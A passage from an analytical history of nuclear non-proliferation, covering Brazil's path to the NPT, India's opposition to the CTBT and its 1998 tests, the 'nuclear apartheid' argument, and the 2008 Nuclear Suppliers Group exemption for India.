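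From the late 1970s the armed forces also ran a secret programme outside safeguards. The navy developed centrifuges to enrich uranium, with a submarine reactor as its stated aim, while the army and air force worked on other nuclear technologies. In 1986 the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* revealed a deep shaft at an air force site in the Serra do Cachimbo that looked like a nuclear test site. How close Brazil came to a weapon remains disputed, and no presidential order to build one is known.

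Civilian rule returned in 1985, but the programme continued at first, and in 1987 President José Sarney announced that Brazil had mastered enrichment. In September 1990 his successor, Fernando Collor, threw lime into the Cachimbo shaft to show that he was closing it. A few days later he told the General Assembly that Brazil was giving up all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones, and so abandoned the right that Silveira had defended in Geneva.

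Argentina had also refused the NPT, and in 1983 it revealed that it had secretly developed a way to enrich uranium. In July 1991 the two countries agreed to ban nuclear explosives of every kind and set up a joint inspection agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. Both governments report their nuclear material to the agency, which sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. That December the two countries and the agency signed an agreement with the IAEA that put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards too. It took effect in 1994.

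Argentina joined the NPT in February 1995. Brazil waited another three and a half years.

### What changed when the treaty had not

The rivalry with Argentina, which had partly been about water, eased first. Vargas describes how Argentina used UN debates to obstruct Brazil's plan to build a dam with Paraguay on the Paraná river. The three countries settled that dispute in 1979, and Brazil and Argentina signed a nuclear co-operation agreement in 1980. Generals governed both countries at the time, so democracy cannot explain why the rapprochement began.

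Democracy helps to explain the end of the secret programme, since a civilian president closed the test site. But Sarney was a civilian too, and he kept the navy's enrichment work going. After the debt crisis of 1982, Brazil also needed foreign credit and could less easily afford several nuclear programmes at once. In 1990 Germany announced that it would require new nuclear customers to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. These pressures would have been much the same even if Brazil had thought the NPT fair.

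In its agreement with Argentina, an equal partner, Brazil accepted nearly all the restrictions that the NPT would have imposed, seven years before it joined the NPT. This suggests that its objection to unequal rules was sincere. Brazil had no legal way to build a bomb once the inspections and the Treaty of Tlatelolco bound it in 1994, yet it refused to join the NPT for four more years. The monopoly charge may have delayed its signature in that time, but it did not keep a weapons option open.

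Even that delay may have had other causes. Argentina had the same complaint and the same inspections, but it joined in 1995 under President Carlos Menem, who wanted close relations with Washington.

Brazil and Argentina could inspect each other as equals because neither had a bomb or a nuclear-armed neighbour. India could not have made the same bargain with China unless China had first disarmed.

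The Government of Brazil's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015) gives the official reasons for joining: the end of the Cold War and the consolidation of the NPT through the stronger review process adopted in 1995. But the treaty's indefinite extension that year also removed the flaw in Castro's comparison with the Charter. If his argument had been decisive, Brazil would have had more reason to stay out after 1995 than before.

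### The complaint after 1998

Brazil did not withdraw the charge when it joined the treaty. Its Congress approved accession on the understanding that the nuclear powers would end the arms race and eliminate their weapons. In a statement published in DefesaNet's *XRNPT* (2022), the Brazilian delegation called its acceptance of the treaty's discriminatory nature a temporary concession. The Brazilian scholar Ismara Izepe de Souza finds that presidents Lula da Silva and Dilma Rousseff revived Castro's language of "freezing" when they called for changes to international institutions. Carnegie Endowment's *Brazil and the Global Nuclear Order* (2015) describes Brazil as criticising an unfair order while seeking a role in it.

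Brazil did change its mind about how other states could respond to the inequality. In about 2005, its foreign ministry published an article on its website setting out the position of the New Agenda Coalition, a group of states, including Brazil, that campaigns for nuclear disarmament. According to the article, the arsenals of the nuclear powers are "no excuse" for other countries to build their own. The coalition also called on India, Israel and Pakistan to join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states, a status that Brazil and India had both refused in 1968.

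Since 1997 the IAEA has asked states to accept an "additional protocol", which requires them to disclose more and gives inspectors access to more places. Brazil has refused to sign one. Its 2008 national defence strategy ruled out further restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament. Brazil may be using its refusal as a bargaining position, but it also has other reasons to resist. In 2004 it screened its centrifuges at Resende from IAEA inspectors to protect what it called industrial secrets, and it argues that its arrangement with Argentina already provides enough assurance.

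Brazil also wants a nuclear-powered submarine. The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not reactors in warships. Inspectors cannot check a submarine's fuel in the usual way while it is at sea, so Brazil's safeguards agreement allows special procedures, which Brazil began discussing with the IAEA in 2022. All five nuclear-weapon states operate such submarines and do not have to account to the IAEA for the fuel, so Brazil can fairly complain of unequal treatment. The project has also given Brazil's navy a lawful use for the enrichment technology it developed in secret.

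## India's case against "nuclear apartheid", 1995 to 1998

India exploded five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, its first since 1974. This time it called them weapons, becoming a declared nuclear power shortly before Brazil joined the NPT that September.

Indian officials put much of the blame on two treaty decisions. In May 1995 the parties to the NPT made it permanent, in return for promises that included a test ban by 1996. The negotiators of that ban, the CTBT, then decided it would take effect only once 44 named states ratified it. They put India on the list eight days after India said it would not sign.

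### India turns against the test ban

India still favoured a test ban when the Geneva talks opened in January 1994. According to *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Mistry, 1998), Indian delegates worried mainly about technical matters, such as how long the treaty would last and whether its inspections would treat every party alike, and mentioned disarmament only vaguely. They also suggested that the treaty should include "key" countries, of which India was plainly one.

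India's tone hardened after the NPT extension. In October 1995 Foreign Minister Pranab Mukherjee told the General Assembly that nuclear and non-nuclear states were supposed to share responsibilities under the NPT, but that "this balance was never honoured" (quoted in Ghose, in *Negotiating the CTBT*). The same month Prime Minister Narasimha Rao said that India would support a test ban only if it included a clear commitment to global disarmament. In January 1996 Arundhati Ghose, India's ambassador to the test-ban talks, proposed that the treaty take effect only after all its parties had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years.

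This was a new condition, since Nehru had called for an end to tests in 1954 without requiring disarmament first. In August 1996 India's ambassador at the United Nations, Prakash Shah, told reporters that measures like the test ban distracted from eliminating nuclear weapons (United Nations (1996)).

India's other, stronger objection was that the draft banned only explosions, so states could go on studying their weapons through computer simulation and "subcritical" experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. These methods are most useful to a state with plenty of data from real explosions, and India had data from only one. As with the partial test ban of 1963, the rule was the same for everyone but put newcomers at a greater disadvantage. Ghose said that the nuclear powers saw the treaty "merely as an instrument against horizontal proliferation", according to Outlook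 India's *The scope of CTBT*. The British government came close to agreeing with her when, that June, a minister told Parliament that the treaty had to include every state able to test if it was to be fully effective as a non-proliferation measure.

Many delegates doubted that India wanted the disarmament it demanded. Rebecca Johnson, who followed the Geneva talks for a group of British disarmament organisations, wrote the fullest history of the negotiations, *Unfinished Business* (2009). *Unfinished Business* reports that India's demand for a disarmament timetable struck many as a way to prepare for refusing to sign the test ban, since the five nuclear-weapon states would never accept one. When thirteen non-aligned states drafted stronger language on disarmament for the preamble, India would not join them. John Holum, the head of the American disarmament agency, told the conference that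 the threat to the test ban now wore "a benign face" (Outlook India, *India Spells Out Its Terms*).

Some Indians agreed. Kanti Bajpai, an Indian scholar of international relations who supported the treaty, told the novelist Amitav Ghosh in an August 1998 interview, "We had no intention of going along with CTBT" (Ghosh, *The Pralay Mythology*). He thought the government wanted to test and needed a way out.

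Events in the winter of 1995 support him. While its diplomats were asking for a wider ban, Rao's government prepared to test at Pokhran, the desert site of the 1974 explosion. American satellites detected the preparations, the story reached the press, and Rao called the tests off. American pressure is the usual explanation, but *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* (Karp 1998) argues that Rao's own doubts mattered more. Bajpai also mentions fears for a weak economy.

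### How India came to be on the list

Most arms control treaties take effect after a modest number of ratifications, and other states join later. The NPT needed ratification by only its three sponsors and forty other states. Article XIV of the CTBT, printed in the Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions*, instead requires ratification by all 44 states on a list. These states took part in the 1996 talks and had nuclear power or research reactors. The clause was meant specifically to bind the five nuclear-weapon states and the three others thought able to test (India, Israel and Pakistan), although the criteria for the list sound neutral.

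Negotiators tried several formulas before they settled on this one.

| Date | States that would have to ratify | Proposed by | Could the treaty take effect without India? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Any 40, including the five nuclear-weapon states | Sweden | Yes |
| 1994–95 | All states on various lists, based on nuclear facilities or a seat at the talks | Russia, Britain, France and later China | No |
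| 28 May 1996 | The 37 states due to host the main monitoring stations or laboratories | Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chairman | No |
| 20 June 1996 | The same 37, but after five years any 75 might be enough | Ramaker | Yes, after a delay |
| 28 June 1996 | The 44 states with reactors and a seat at the talks | Ramaker | No |
| 8 August 1996 | Any 65 | India | Yes |

The governments that insisted on including India had different reasons. China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor. Russia wanted to make sure that China joined, and may have thought that China would stay out if India did. Michael Weston, the British ambassador, argued that requiring a set number of states to join would not guarantee that the ones that mattered did. British officials also expected that a strict clause would reassure Pakistan, which would then sign and leave India isolated outside the treaty. Egypt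 supported the clause with Israel in mind. The United States would have accepted a looser clause, but it was preoccupied with inspections and noticed the problem late.

In early June George Perkovich, an American specialist on India's nuclear policy, circulated a memo warning that making the treaty depend on India was self-defeating if India was unlikely to sign.

On 20 June Ghose announced that India could not subscribe to the treaty in its present form, and for the first time in the talks she gave national security as a reason. She also said that India would not accept any wording that affected its sovereign right to decide whether to join. Six days later India withdrew its monitoring stations, on which the list of 37 relied. At a meeting late that evening, Weston reportedly said that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook". Ghose replied that India was no longer a colony and would not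 be bullied.

Ramaker then switched to the list based on reactors, which India could not leave by withdrawing a few seismographs. President Clinton raised the matter with the British prime minister, John Major, at a summit in Lyon. British officials then telephoned Weston and told him to be more flexible, but the call came too late.

The Americans and others had called the text of 28 June final, but they reopened it to meet a Chinese demand about the votes needed for an inspection. India also resented that nobody would reopen it for India. It therefore blocked the text in the Geneva conference, which works by consensus. Belgium then adopted the text as a national paper and Australia took it to the General Assembly, as The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* describes. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996. India declared that it would "never sign this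 unequal Treaty, not now, not later".

Unlike China, which complained in 1963 that three governments had written a treaty without it, India took part in these talks from the first day. It objected that the others had made the treaty's entry into force depend on India. Its own August proposal would have let the test ban take effect without it. The strict clause also failed to bring in Pakistan, which supported the treaty in the General Assembly but refused to sign before India did. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2026) explains that the treaty still cannot take effect until every state on the list has ratified it.

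### Whether the clause bound India

Indian officials also called the clause illegal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot create obligations for a state without its consent. Ghose told the Geneva conference on 20 August that no multilateral negotiation had ever denied a sovereign country its right of voluntary consent (United Nations (1996)).

The rule is real, but Article XIV does not break it, because it does not oblige India to do anything. Under the article, the obligations of the states that sign do not take effect until India and the other 43 states have ratified. The negotiating committee recorded that the article put no legal duty on a state outside the treaty, and Ramaker said that it left every state free to decide for itself. India therefore broke no law when it refused.

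India had better grounds for complaining about pressure. If the treaty has not taken effect after three years, the states that have ratified it may meet and agree on "measures consistent with international law" to bring it into force sooner. Indian officials feared that this meant sanctions. Ramaker answered that the paragraph did not refer to Security Council measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows sanctions and force. His answer did not rule out penalties that governments might impose on their own, and Mistry reports that it did not reassure India. Still, the clause also gave India leverage, because India could hold up the treaty for everyone else and seek something in return for letting it proceed.

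### Jaswant Singh's argument

In March 1998 a coalition led by the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, took office under Atal Bihari Vajpayee. It tested within two months. That autumn Vajpayee's adviser Jaswant Singh defended the tests in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. The argument of Singh (1998), in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, can be set out in steps:

1. Nuclear weapons deter attack, and the states that have them treat this as a legitimate reason to keep them.
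2. All nations' security interests are equally legitimate, so there is no principle that allows deterrence to some states and denies it to India.
3. Therefore either every state must give up nuclear weapons, or every state must have equal security.
4. The nuclear powers will not disarm, and by making the NPT permanent they have legitimised their weapons for good.
5. India has no nuclear protector, and it lies between two nuclear-armed states that work together, China and Pakistan.

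He concluded that India had to use its nuclear option. A minister in the previous, non-BJP government had already taken the second step in this argument, telling Parliament in July 1996 that India never accepted that some countries could legitimately rely on nuclear weapons while denying others that right (Lok Sabha 1996).

Indian diplomats had complained of "atomic apartheid" in 1967, when the subject was peaceful nuclear explosions. Singh used the word to mean that nuclear weapons protected most of the world's states, including many that owned none, and left others exposed. He described a "club" stretching from Vancouver to Vladivostok, in which four nuclear powers protected their partners. He added the rest of the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia, which he said were under American protection, and China, which had its own weapons. In his account, only Africa and southern Asia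 remained outside. He called these "differentiated standards of national security" a "sort of international nuclear apartheid".

His map overstated the reach of nuclear protection. Many of the countries between Vancouver and Vladivostok had no promise of defence from anyone, and Latin American governments had declared their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Nearly all the African states, which he placed outside the club with India, had joined the NPT. But he was right that India's position differed from that of a country like Japan, which could renounce nuclear weapons and still count on American ones.

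#### Is deterrence legitimate for anyone?

Indian opponents of the bomb rejected the first step. In Himal's *Doomsday clock*, a critic of the tests pointed out that India had long called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent" and denied that it was a rational way to meet a threat. If that view is right, the arsenals of the five nuclear powers are wrong and should be eliminated, and India cannot use them as a precedent.

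Singh was not quite consistent on this. He praised the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on the duty to negotiate disarmament. If states have that duty, the extension of the NPT, which also extended its disarmament article, cannot have made the five arsenals legitimate for ever. Still, the first step of his argument was hard to dispute as a description of what the nuclear powers were doing.

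#### Can an unequal rule be fair?

"If deterrence works in the West," Singh asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?"

Joseph Nye, an American political scientist who had worked on non-proliferation in the Carter administration, had offered an answer in 1985 in *NPT: The Logic of Inequality*. He argued that equality in nuclear weapons is not worth having if pursuing it makes nuclear war more likely. Each additional nuclear state brings new chances of accident and miscalculation, so a state without the weapons can reasonably prefer an unequal treaty to a world in which everyone is free to arm. The argument does not depend on believing that Indians are less responsible than the French. The nuclear powers, for their part, have to reduce the dangers of their own arsenals and take the security of other states seriously.

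Nye's argument works well for Brazil, which was safer in a region without nuclear weapons, but less well for India. The treaty allowed China to have the bomb, and China had helped Pakistan towards one, so the rule had not kept nuclear weapons out of India's neighbourhood. A state that bears the risk of an unequal rule and gains little from it has a real complaint, even if the rule makes the world as a whole safer.

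Bajpai thought the rule could still have benefited India. India had tested a device in 1974 and Pakistan had never tested one, so a test ban would have frozen India's lead. It would also have stopped China from improving its weapons. India's conventional forces were stronger than Pakistan's, an advantage that mattered most if neither side had a bomb.

#### What would equal security require?

Singh's third step leaves out that a state can become more secure without its own bomb, through another state's protection or a regional agreement. India sought protection in 1967 but got only weak promises. In September 1996 a journalist asked Indian diplomats about reports that some governments might now help with India's nuclear security concerns. Shah said he had seen a statement by Clinton to that effect. Ghose added only that eliminating nuclear weapons would best guarantee India's security, according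 to the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996). She showed no interest in exploring the offer, though it may have been empty.

The principle that every state outside the nuclear club is entitled to equal security through nuclear weapons also has no obvious stopping point. Under it, Pakistan was as entitled to them as India, and so is most of Africa. Pakistan tested a little over two weeks after India. Singh presented this as proof that India had been right about Pakistan's secret programme, and Pakistan had indeed been able to build a bomb for about a decade. But Karp describes Pakistan's nuclear policy as explicitly reactive, and India's tests gave it both a reason and an excuse to hold its own. Singh accepted that Pakistan was now a nuclear-weapon state but did not say which states should come next.

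#### Why "apartheid"?

In a 2001 article on "nuclear apartheid", the political scientist Shampa Biswas took the racial charge seriously, agreeing that the nuclear order reflects older hierarchies in which Western governments trust themselves with weapons they think too dangerous for the Third World. But she argued that the BJP was using the language of race to win India a place in that order and to rally a nation it defined as Hindu, which left India's Muslims at the margins.

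A remark by a BJP spokesman in 1993 fits her reading. *Think Again* (Perkovich, 1998) quotes him as saying that Indians did not want to be "treated as oriental blackies" and that the bomb would bring prestige. He was objecting to India's place in a racial ranking, and his words suggest that he did not object to the ranking itself. The comparison with South Africa is awkward for the same reason, because opponents of apartheid there wanted to abolish a system of privilege, while India was asking to benefit from one.

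Singh could reply that India still called for total disarmament and had only stopped waiting for it. This reply is fair but limited, and China had made the same argument in 1964.

### Why India tested

India already had nuclear weapons before its 1998 tests. According to Kampani (1998), in *From Existential to Minimum Deterrence*, Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi approved the building of usable weapons in 1988, and India had a small secret arsenal by 1990. Neither treaty decision can have caused India to build these weapons, so the question is why it brought them into the open in 1998.

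The approaching test ban partly explains why India tested when it did. After 1995 Indian strategists argued that the country had to test its newer designs while it was still politically possible. The scientists who had worked on the 1974 device were getting older, and their successors needed data. From September 1999 the states that had ratified the CTBT could meet to discuss how to press the others to ratify it.

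But this pressure came from a deadline, and a test ban that treated every country equally would have set the same deadline. The wider ban that Ghose asked for in Geneva would have been even worse for Indian weapons designers, because it would also have banned their laboratory experiments.

The dispute over the list of 44 matters even less. Vajpayee first became prime minister on 16 May 1996 and, according to later reports, ordered nuclear tests at once. The scientists needed about a month to get ready, but his government fell in less than two weeks. The chairman's first draft that made the treaty depend on India appeared twelve days after Vajpayee took office. Other governments had already been asking for such a rule, but it was not yet in any agreed text, and Rao had prepared his own tests months before.

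In a letter to Clinton after the tests, Vajpayee justified them by citing the unsettled border with China and Chinese help for Pakistan's nuclear programme. Singh wrote a few months later that the tests "were not directed against any country", which is hard to reconcile with the letter. Kampani thinks the danger was real but had not grown. India and China had been getting on better since the late 1980s and had withdrawn troops from the border, and Pakistan had relied more on technology bought and smuggled from Europe than on China. He adds that after the tests, Indian diplomats put more effort into winning recognition for India as a nuclear power than into arms control talks with China and Pakistan.

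Pakistan flew a new missile, the Ghauri, on 6 April 1998. A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, the head of India's defence research, said the government gave the final order thirty days before India's nuclear tests, which would be just after that flight. Karp suspects the real decision came within days of the March election. Either way, the BJP had wanted to test nuclear weapons two years before the Ghauri flew.

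Kampani puts more weight on domestic politics. The BJP had about a quarter of the vote and led a fragile coalition of thirteen parties, and its partners would not support the more divisive parts of its Hindu nationalist programme. It could pursue nuclear weapons without splitting the coalition, and in polls after the tests, more than 90 per cent of Indians approved. Singh denied any electoral motive, arguing that one simple, low-yield device would have been enough to please voters, whereas India had tested several types, including what it said was a thermonuclear one.

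That is a good argument against the view that the tests were only about votes. It also suggests that the scientists had influence, since they had the most to learn from a range of devices. They had institutional reasons to want tests too, because weapons would help justify their funding. India's nuclear establishment had promised 10,000 megawatts of electricity by 1980 and by 1998 was producing about 1,800. Kalam's organisation was years behind on a tank, a fighter aircraft and a nuclear submarine.

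The BJP's coming to power explains when India tested better than it explains why. Rao, of the rival Congress Party, had come close to testing, and Karp thinks another government might well have tested sooner or later.

Bajpai recalls a debate at India's National Defence College in which he went through the possible conflicts with China and argued that nuclear weapons would not help in any of them. K. Subrahmanyam, the best-known advocate of an Indian bomb, said that Bajpai had it more or less right. Asked why India then needed the bomb, Subrahmanyam answered that when India bargained with China over the border, the public had to see an agreement between equals. Bajpai was on the other side of the argument and may have sharpened the story. But the answer he reports is a complaint about rank, much like Chen Yi's remark in 1963 that China must not remain a second-class nation.

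Perkovich gives the sense of injustice a larger role than Kampani does. He notes that nothing in politics moves people as much as perceived unfairness, whether or not outsiders find the charge of racism convincing. He seems right about the treaties. Karp writes that by the mid-1990s nobody in New Delhi who praised the NPT or the CTBT could expect to be taken seriously. The monopoly charge helped make signing politically impossible, which removed the main alternative to testing. The charge is less convincing as an explanation for the tests themselves, because several Indian governments had wanted to test for reasons of their own.

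### The offer to sign and the talks with Washington

Within days of its tests, India's government said that it might accept some of the CTBT's obligations. In September 1998 Vajpayee told the United Nations that India was ready to conclude talks on joining, so that it would not delay the treaty's entry into force beyond September 1999. The treaty still had no timetable for disarmament, still allowed laboratory experiments and still listed India among the 44 states that had to ratify it. Two years earlier, India had called the treaty unequal and promised never to sign. India's government had changed since then, but the more important change was that India now had its test data.

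Singh was by then negotiating with Strobe Talbott, the American deputy secretary of state. They met fourteen times in seven countries over two and a half years. In a draft letter of August 1998, Talbott (1998), in *Letter, Strobe Talbott to Jaswant Singh (Draft)*, made four requests:

- India should sign and ratify the CTBT by September 1999.
- It should stop making nuclear material for weapons while governments negotiated a treaty to ban production.
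- It should limit its nuclear-capable missiles to two types and keep the warheads separate from the launchers.
- It should adopt the export rules of the main supplier groups.

The list did not include joining the NPT, which the Security Council had urged India to do in June. Talbott still called Indian membership a long-term goal, but he agreed to set it aside for the time being. The United States was now discussing how large India's arsenal should be.

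Talbott recalls in Brookings' *The Lost Half Century* (2004) that the Indians saw the dispute as one of sovereignty, security and equity. They asked why five countries had a recognised right to the bomb and India did not. He offered a compromise in which Washington would let the bomb matter less to the relationship if India agreed to limits. In his account, the Indian government meant from the start to hold out until the Americans got used to a nuclear-armed India. If the apartheid charge was a bargaining position, India wanted recognition for itself and could be satisfied while the rules stayed unequal for everyone else.

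Talbott had warned Singh that he could not recommend a visit by Clinton without decisive progress on all four requests. In October 1999 the US Senate voted down the CTBT, which made it awkward for Washington to press other countries to ratify it. Clinton went to India in March 2000 even though India had still not signed the treaty. Talbott concedes that, of the two, Singh came closer to getting what he wanted.

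## Export controls on India and the exemption of 2008

The export controls that cut India's nuclear industry off from most foreign suppliers remained in place after Clinton's visit in March 2000. Other governments had built up these controls since India's 1974 nuclear explosion. In 2008 the same governments exempted India from their main rule, although India had still signed neither the NPT nor the CTBT.

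### How the suppliers cut India off

In 1975, the year after India used a Canadian-supplied reactor to make a nuclear explosive, seven governments that sold nuclear equipment began meeting in London to prevent a repetition. They were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, Japan and West Germany, and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's own account of its history appears in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The group's guidelines, first published in 1978, are not legally binding, and each member applies them through its own export licences.

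At first the guidelines restricted India only mildly. A member could still sell India a reactor as long as inspectors had access to that reactor, even if they had no access to India's other facilities. The United States went further in its Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which barred exports of reactors and fuel to any non-nuclear-weapon state that did not have safeguards on all its nuclear activities. India counted as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and its two American reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, ran on American enriched uranium. President Carter allowed a last shipment in 1980, and France took over the supply in 1982.

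The other suppliers adopted the American standard in 1992, after inspectors had found a secret weapons programme in Iraq. From then on, they required safeguards on everything before any significant new sale to a non-nuclear-weapon state. They also began to control "dual-use" goods, which have ordinary industrial uses as well as nuclear ones. Russia still sold India fuel for Tarapur, arguing that the reactors would be unsafe without it, according to Hibbs (2024), in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*

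India regarded the group as an unjust cartel. The 1992 rule did not apply to the five nuclear-weapon states, and India had no part in writing it. The group's history acknowledges that outsiders resent requirements "made without their participation", but says the group has always aimed to prevent proliferation while helping peaceful trade.

### What the controls cost India

In 2006 India had 15 power reactors with a combined capacity of 3.04 gigawatts, which produced 2.8 per cent of its electricity (Ministry of External Affairs, *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005*, 2006). China had more than twice that capacity in nine reactors, and France had 63 gigawatts. The standard Indian reactor produced 220 megawatts, about a fifth as much as a typical American one.

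Export controls explain only part of this. The Ministry of External Affairs acknowledged that India had devoted fewer resources to its nuclear programme than the five nuclear-weapon states had to theirs.

The fuel shortage is easier to blame on the controls, because India has only about 1 per cent of the world's known uranium. Its nuclear capacity roughly doubled between 2007 and 2026, to 8.8 gigawatts, but its nuclear output had more than tripled by 2025. This suggests that many reactors had been running well below capacity before India could import fuel, which it now does for 16 reactors.

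Weapons need far less uranium than a fleet of power stations, so the controls limited India's electricity much more than its bombs. Because of the controls, Indian engineers also learned to manage without foreign help. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told a US Senate committee in 2008 that sanctions had slowed nuclear energy in India but made the country self-sufficient and a world leader in fast reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. His claim about fast reactors was generous. India was already building a prototype at Kalpakkam in 2006, but it was still presenting that reactor's first self-sustaining chain reaction as news at the United Nations in October 2026, as the Free Press Journal's *India Deepens Nuclear Science Cooperation With Global South As 'Vishwa Bandhu'* (2026) reported.

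Self-sufficiency also weakened the controls, because suppliers could demand inspections of what they sold but not of the reactors India built on its own.

### The bargain of July 2005

President George W. Bush took office in 2001 wanting closer ties with India, which his administration saw as a counterweight to China. On 18 July 2005 he and Manmohan Singh, the Indian prime minister, announced a bargain in the White House's *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005). Bush called India "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology" that should have the same benefits as other such states. Kennedy had made the same distinction between responsible and irresponsible states in 1963, but Bush applied it in India's favour.

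Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law, to persuade other suppliers to change their rules, and to help find fuel for Tarapur. Singh promised that India would:

- separate its civil nuclear plants from its military ones, and put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards;
- sign an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, for the civil plants;
- continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests;
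- work with the United States towards a treaty to end production of nuclear material for weapons;
- not transfer enrichment or plutonium-separation technology to states without it;
- follow the suppliers' export rules.

Only the first two were new. By March 2006 the Indian government was listing the other four among commitments it had already fulfilled.

India had fully agreed to only one of the four requests Talbott made in 1998, the one about export rules, and the United States was now offering India far more.

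### Fourteen reactors out of twenty-two

The two governments agreed on the separation plan in March 2006. It covered 22 power reactors, some still under construction. Varadarajan (2006), in *Nuclear separation plan*, listed which reactors India would open to inspectors and when.

| Reactors | Number | Under inspection? |
|---|---|---|
| Tarapur 1–2, Rajasthan 1–2 | 4 | Already |
| Kudankulam 1–2, bought from Russia | 2 | From 2006 |
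| Rajasthan 3–6, Kakrapar 1–2, Narora 1–2 | 8 | In stages, 2007 to 2014 |
| Madras 1–2, Tarapur 3–4, Kaiga 1–4 | 8 | No |

The Indian government emphasised that the share of capacity under safeguards would rise from 19 to 65 per cent. Much of that increase came from the two large reactors at Kudankulam, which Russia had sold on condition of inspection anyway. The plan added eight small Indian-built reactors. The eight reactors that India kept outside safeguards had a combined capacity of 2,400 megawatts.

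India also kept inspectors out of its two fast reactors at Kalpakkam and the plants that made material for its weapons. It agreed that in 2010 it would shut CIRUS, the reactor that made the plutonium for the 1974 explosion. In *Statement regarding the discussion on Civil Nuclear Energy Cooperation*, Manmohan Singh (2006) told Parliament that this was preferable to letting inspectors into the research centre where the reactor stood. He also said that India alone would decide whether any future reactor was civil, and that there would be "no capping of our strategic programme".

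He had also secured protection against another interruption in fuel supply like the one at Tarapur. The United States would support an Indian fuel reserve and, if supplies stopped, would call together other suppliers to restore them. In return, India accepted permanent inspections of its civil reactors. These terms were stricter than those for the five nuclear-weapon states, which can withdraw plants from inspection. But India reserved the right to take "corrective measures", which the plan did not define, if foreign fuel stopped arriving.

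Singh's communist allies thought the agreement tied India too closely to Washington and withdrew their support. His government survived a confidence vote on 22 July 2008 by 275 votes to 256. Ten days later the IAEA's board unanimously approved the inspection agreement, according to a 2008 statement to Parliament, *Suo-Motu Statement by Mr. Pranab Mukherjee, Minister of External Affairs*.

### The suppliers' exemption

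The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so any member could have stopped the exemption. A first meeting in August 2008 ended without agreement because Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and others wanted more conditions. The American government pressed the reluctant members directly.

On 5 September, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group was meeting again in Vienna, India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee (2008), restated India's promises and its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The group adopted the exemption the next day. Members may now sell India reactors, fuel and dual-use goods for peaceful use in plants under safeguards, even though not all of India's nuclear facilities are under safeguards (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2008). The special restraints on selling enrichment and plutonium-separation technology still apply.

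The reluctant members did not get an automatic penalty for another nuclear test. The text notes India's voluntary halt to testing and allows any member to call a meeting if it thinks circumstances require one. It does not refer directly to future tests, as Rediff reported in *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008). Mukherjee had told Parliament that India kept "the sovereign right to test". Individual governments could still stop selling to India if it tested, but revoking the exemption would require consensus.

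Manmohan Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, welcomed the end of India's isolation and of the "technology denial regime". In October 2004 he had asked for a framework based on "principles of equality", but he accepted an exception for India that left the regime in force for everyone else. India's complaint about export controls therefore worked as a bargaining position, since India settled for a concession that did not make the rules more equal.

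### Stronger rules or a reward for refusal

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported the agreement because he thought it would bring India closer to the effort against proliferation. Inspectors gained permanent access to plants they had never seen, and India, which was able to export sensitive technology, promised not to. Three decades of export controls had also failed to bring India into the NPT. If nothing would, the realistic alternative to the agreement was an India outside the treaty with fewer obligations.

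Critics thought the United States had given up too much. Rajkumar (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment the day after the joint statement, called it a sweeping reversal of American and international policy. The Congressional Research Service (2006) noted that under the existing standard, only safeguards on all of a country's nuclear facilities gave adequate assurance that trade would not help a weapons programme, and that the Bush administration was asking Congress to accept less. Inspecting fourteen of India's reactors would not stop it from making plutonium in the other eight. Imported fuel could help it do so by freeing its own scarce uranium for weapons.

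Ashley Tellis, who advised the American negotiators, disputed the claim that uranium imports would make a large Indian arsenal possible. He calculated that India could use its own reserves and the eight uninspected reactors to make at least 12,000 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, enough for more than 2,000 bombs. No Indian official or analyst had proposed anything close to that number, so a lack of uranium was not what kept the arsenal small. This is a good reply, but it also shows that the new inspections could do little to prevent a large arsenal.

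The charge that the agreement rewarded India for refusing to join the NPT is harder to answer. Brazil and Argentina had joined the treaty and put all their nuclear material under safeguards, and so kept their access to nuclear trade. India got most of the same access while keeping its weapons and a third of its reactor capacity closed to inspectors. Still, few governments could hope to copy India, which had first accepted three decades of isolation and had a large market and a rivalry with China that made the United States want closer ties. No state has left the NPT since 2008 to seek a similar deal.

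The agreement has produced less trade than either side expected. India planned twelve reactors with American and French companies, but none had been built by late 2024. Hibbs reports that officials in the supplier countries blamed India's liability law, which exposed equipment makers to claims after an accident, more than India's absence from the NPT. India replaced that law in 2025 and now intends to open its nuclear sector to private and foreign investors, according to The Express Tribune's *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology* (2026).

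### Pakistan's objections

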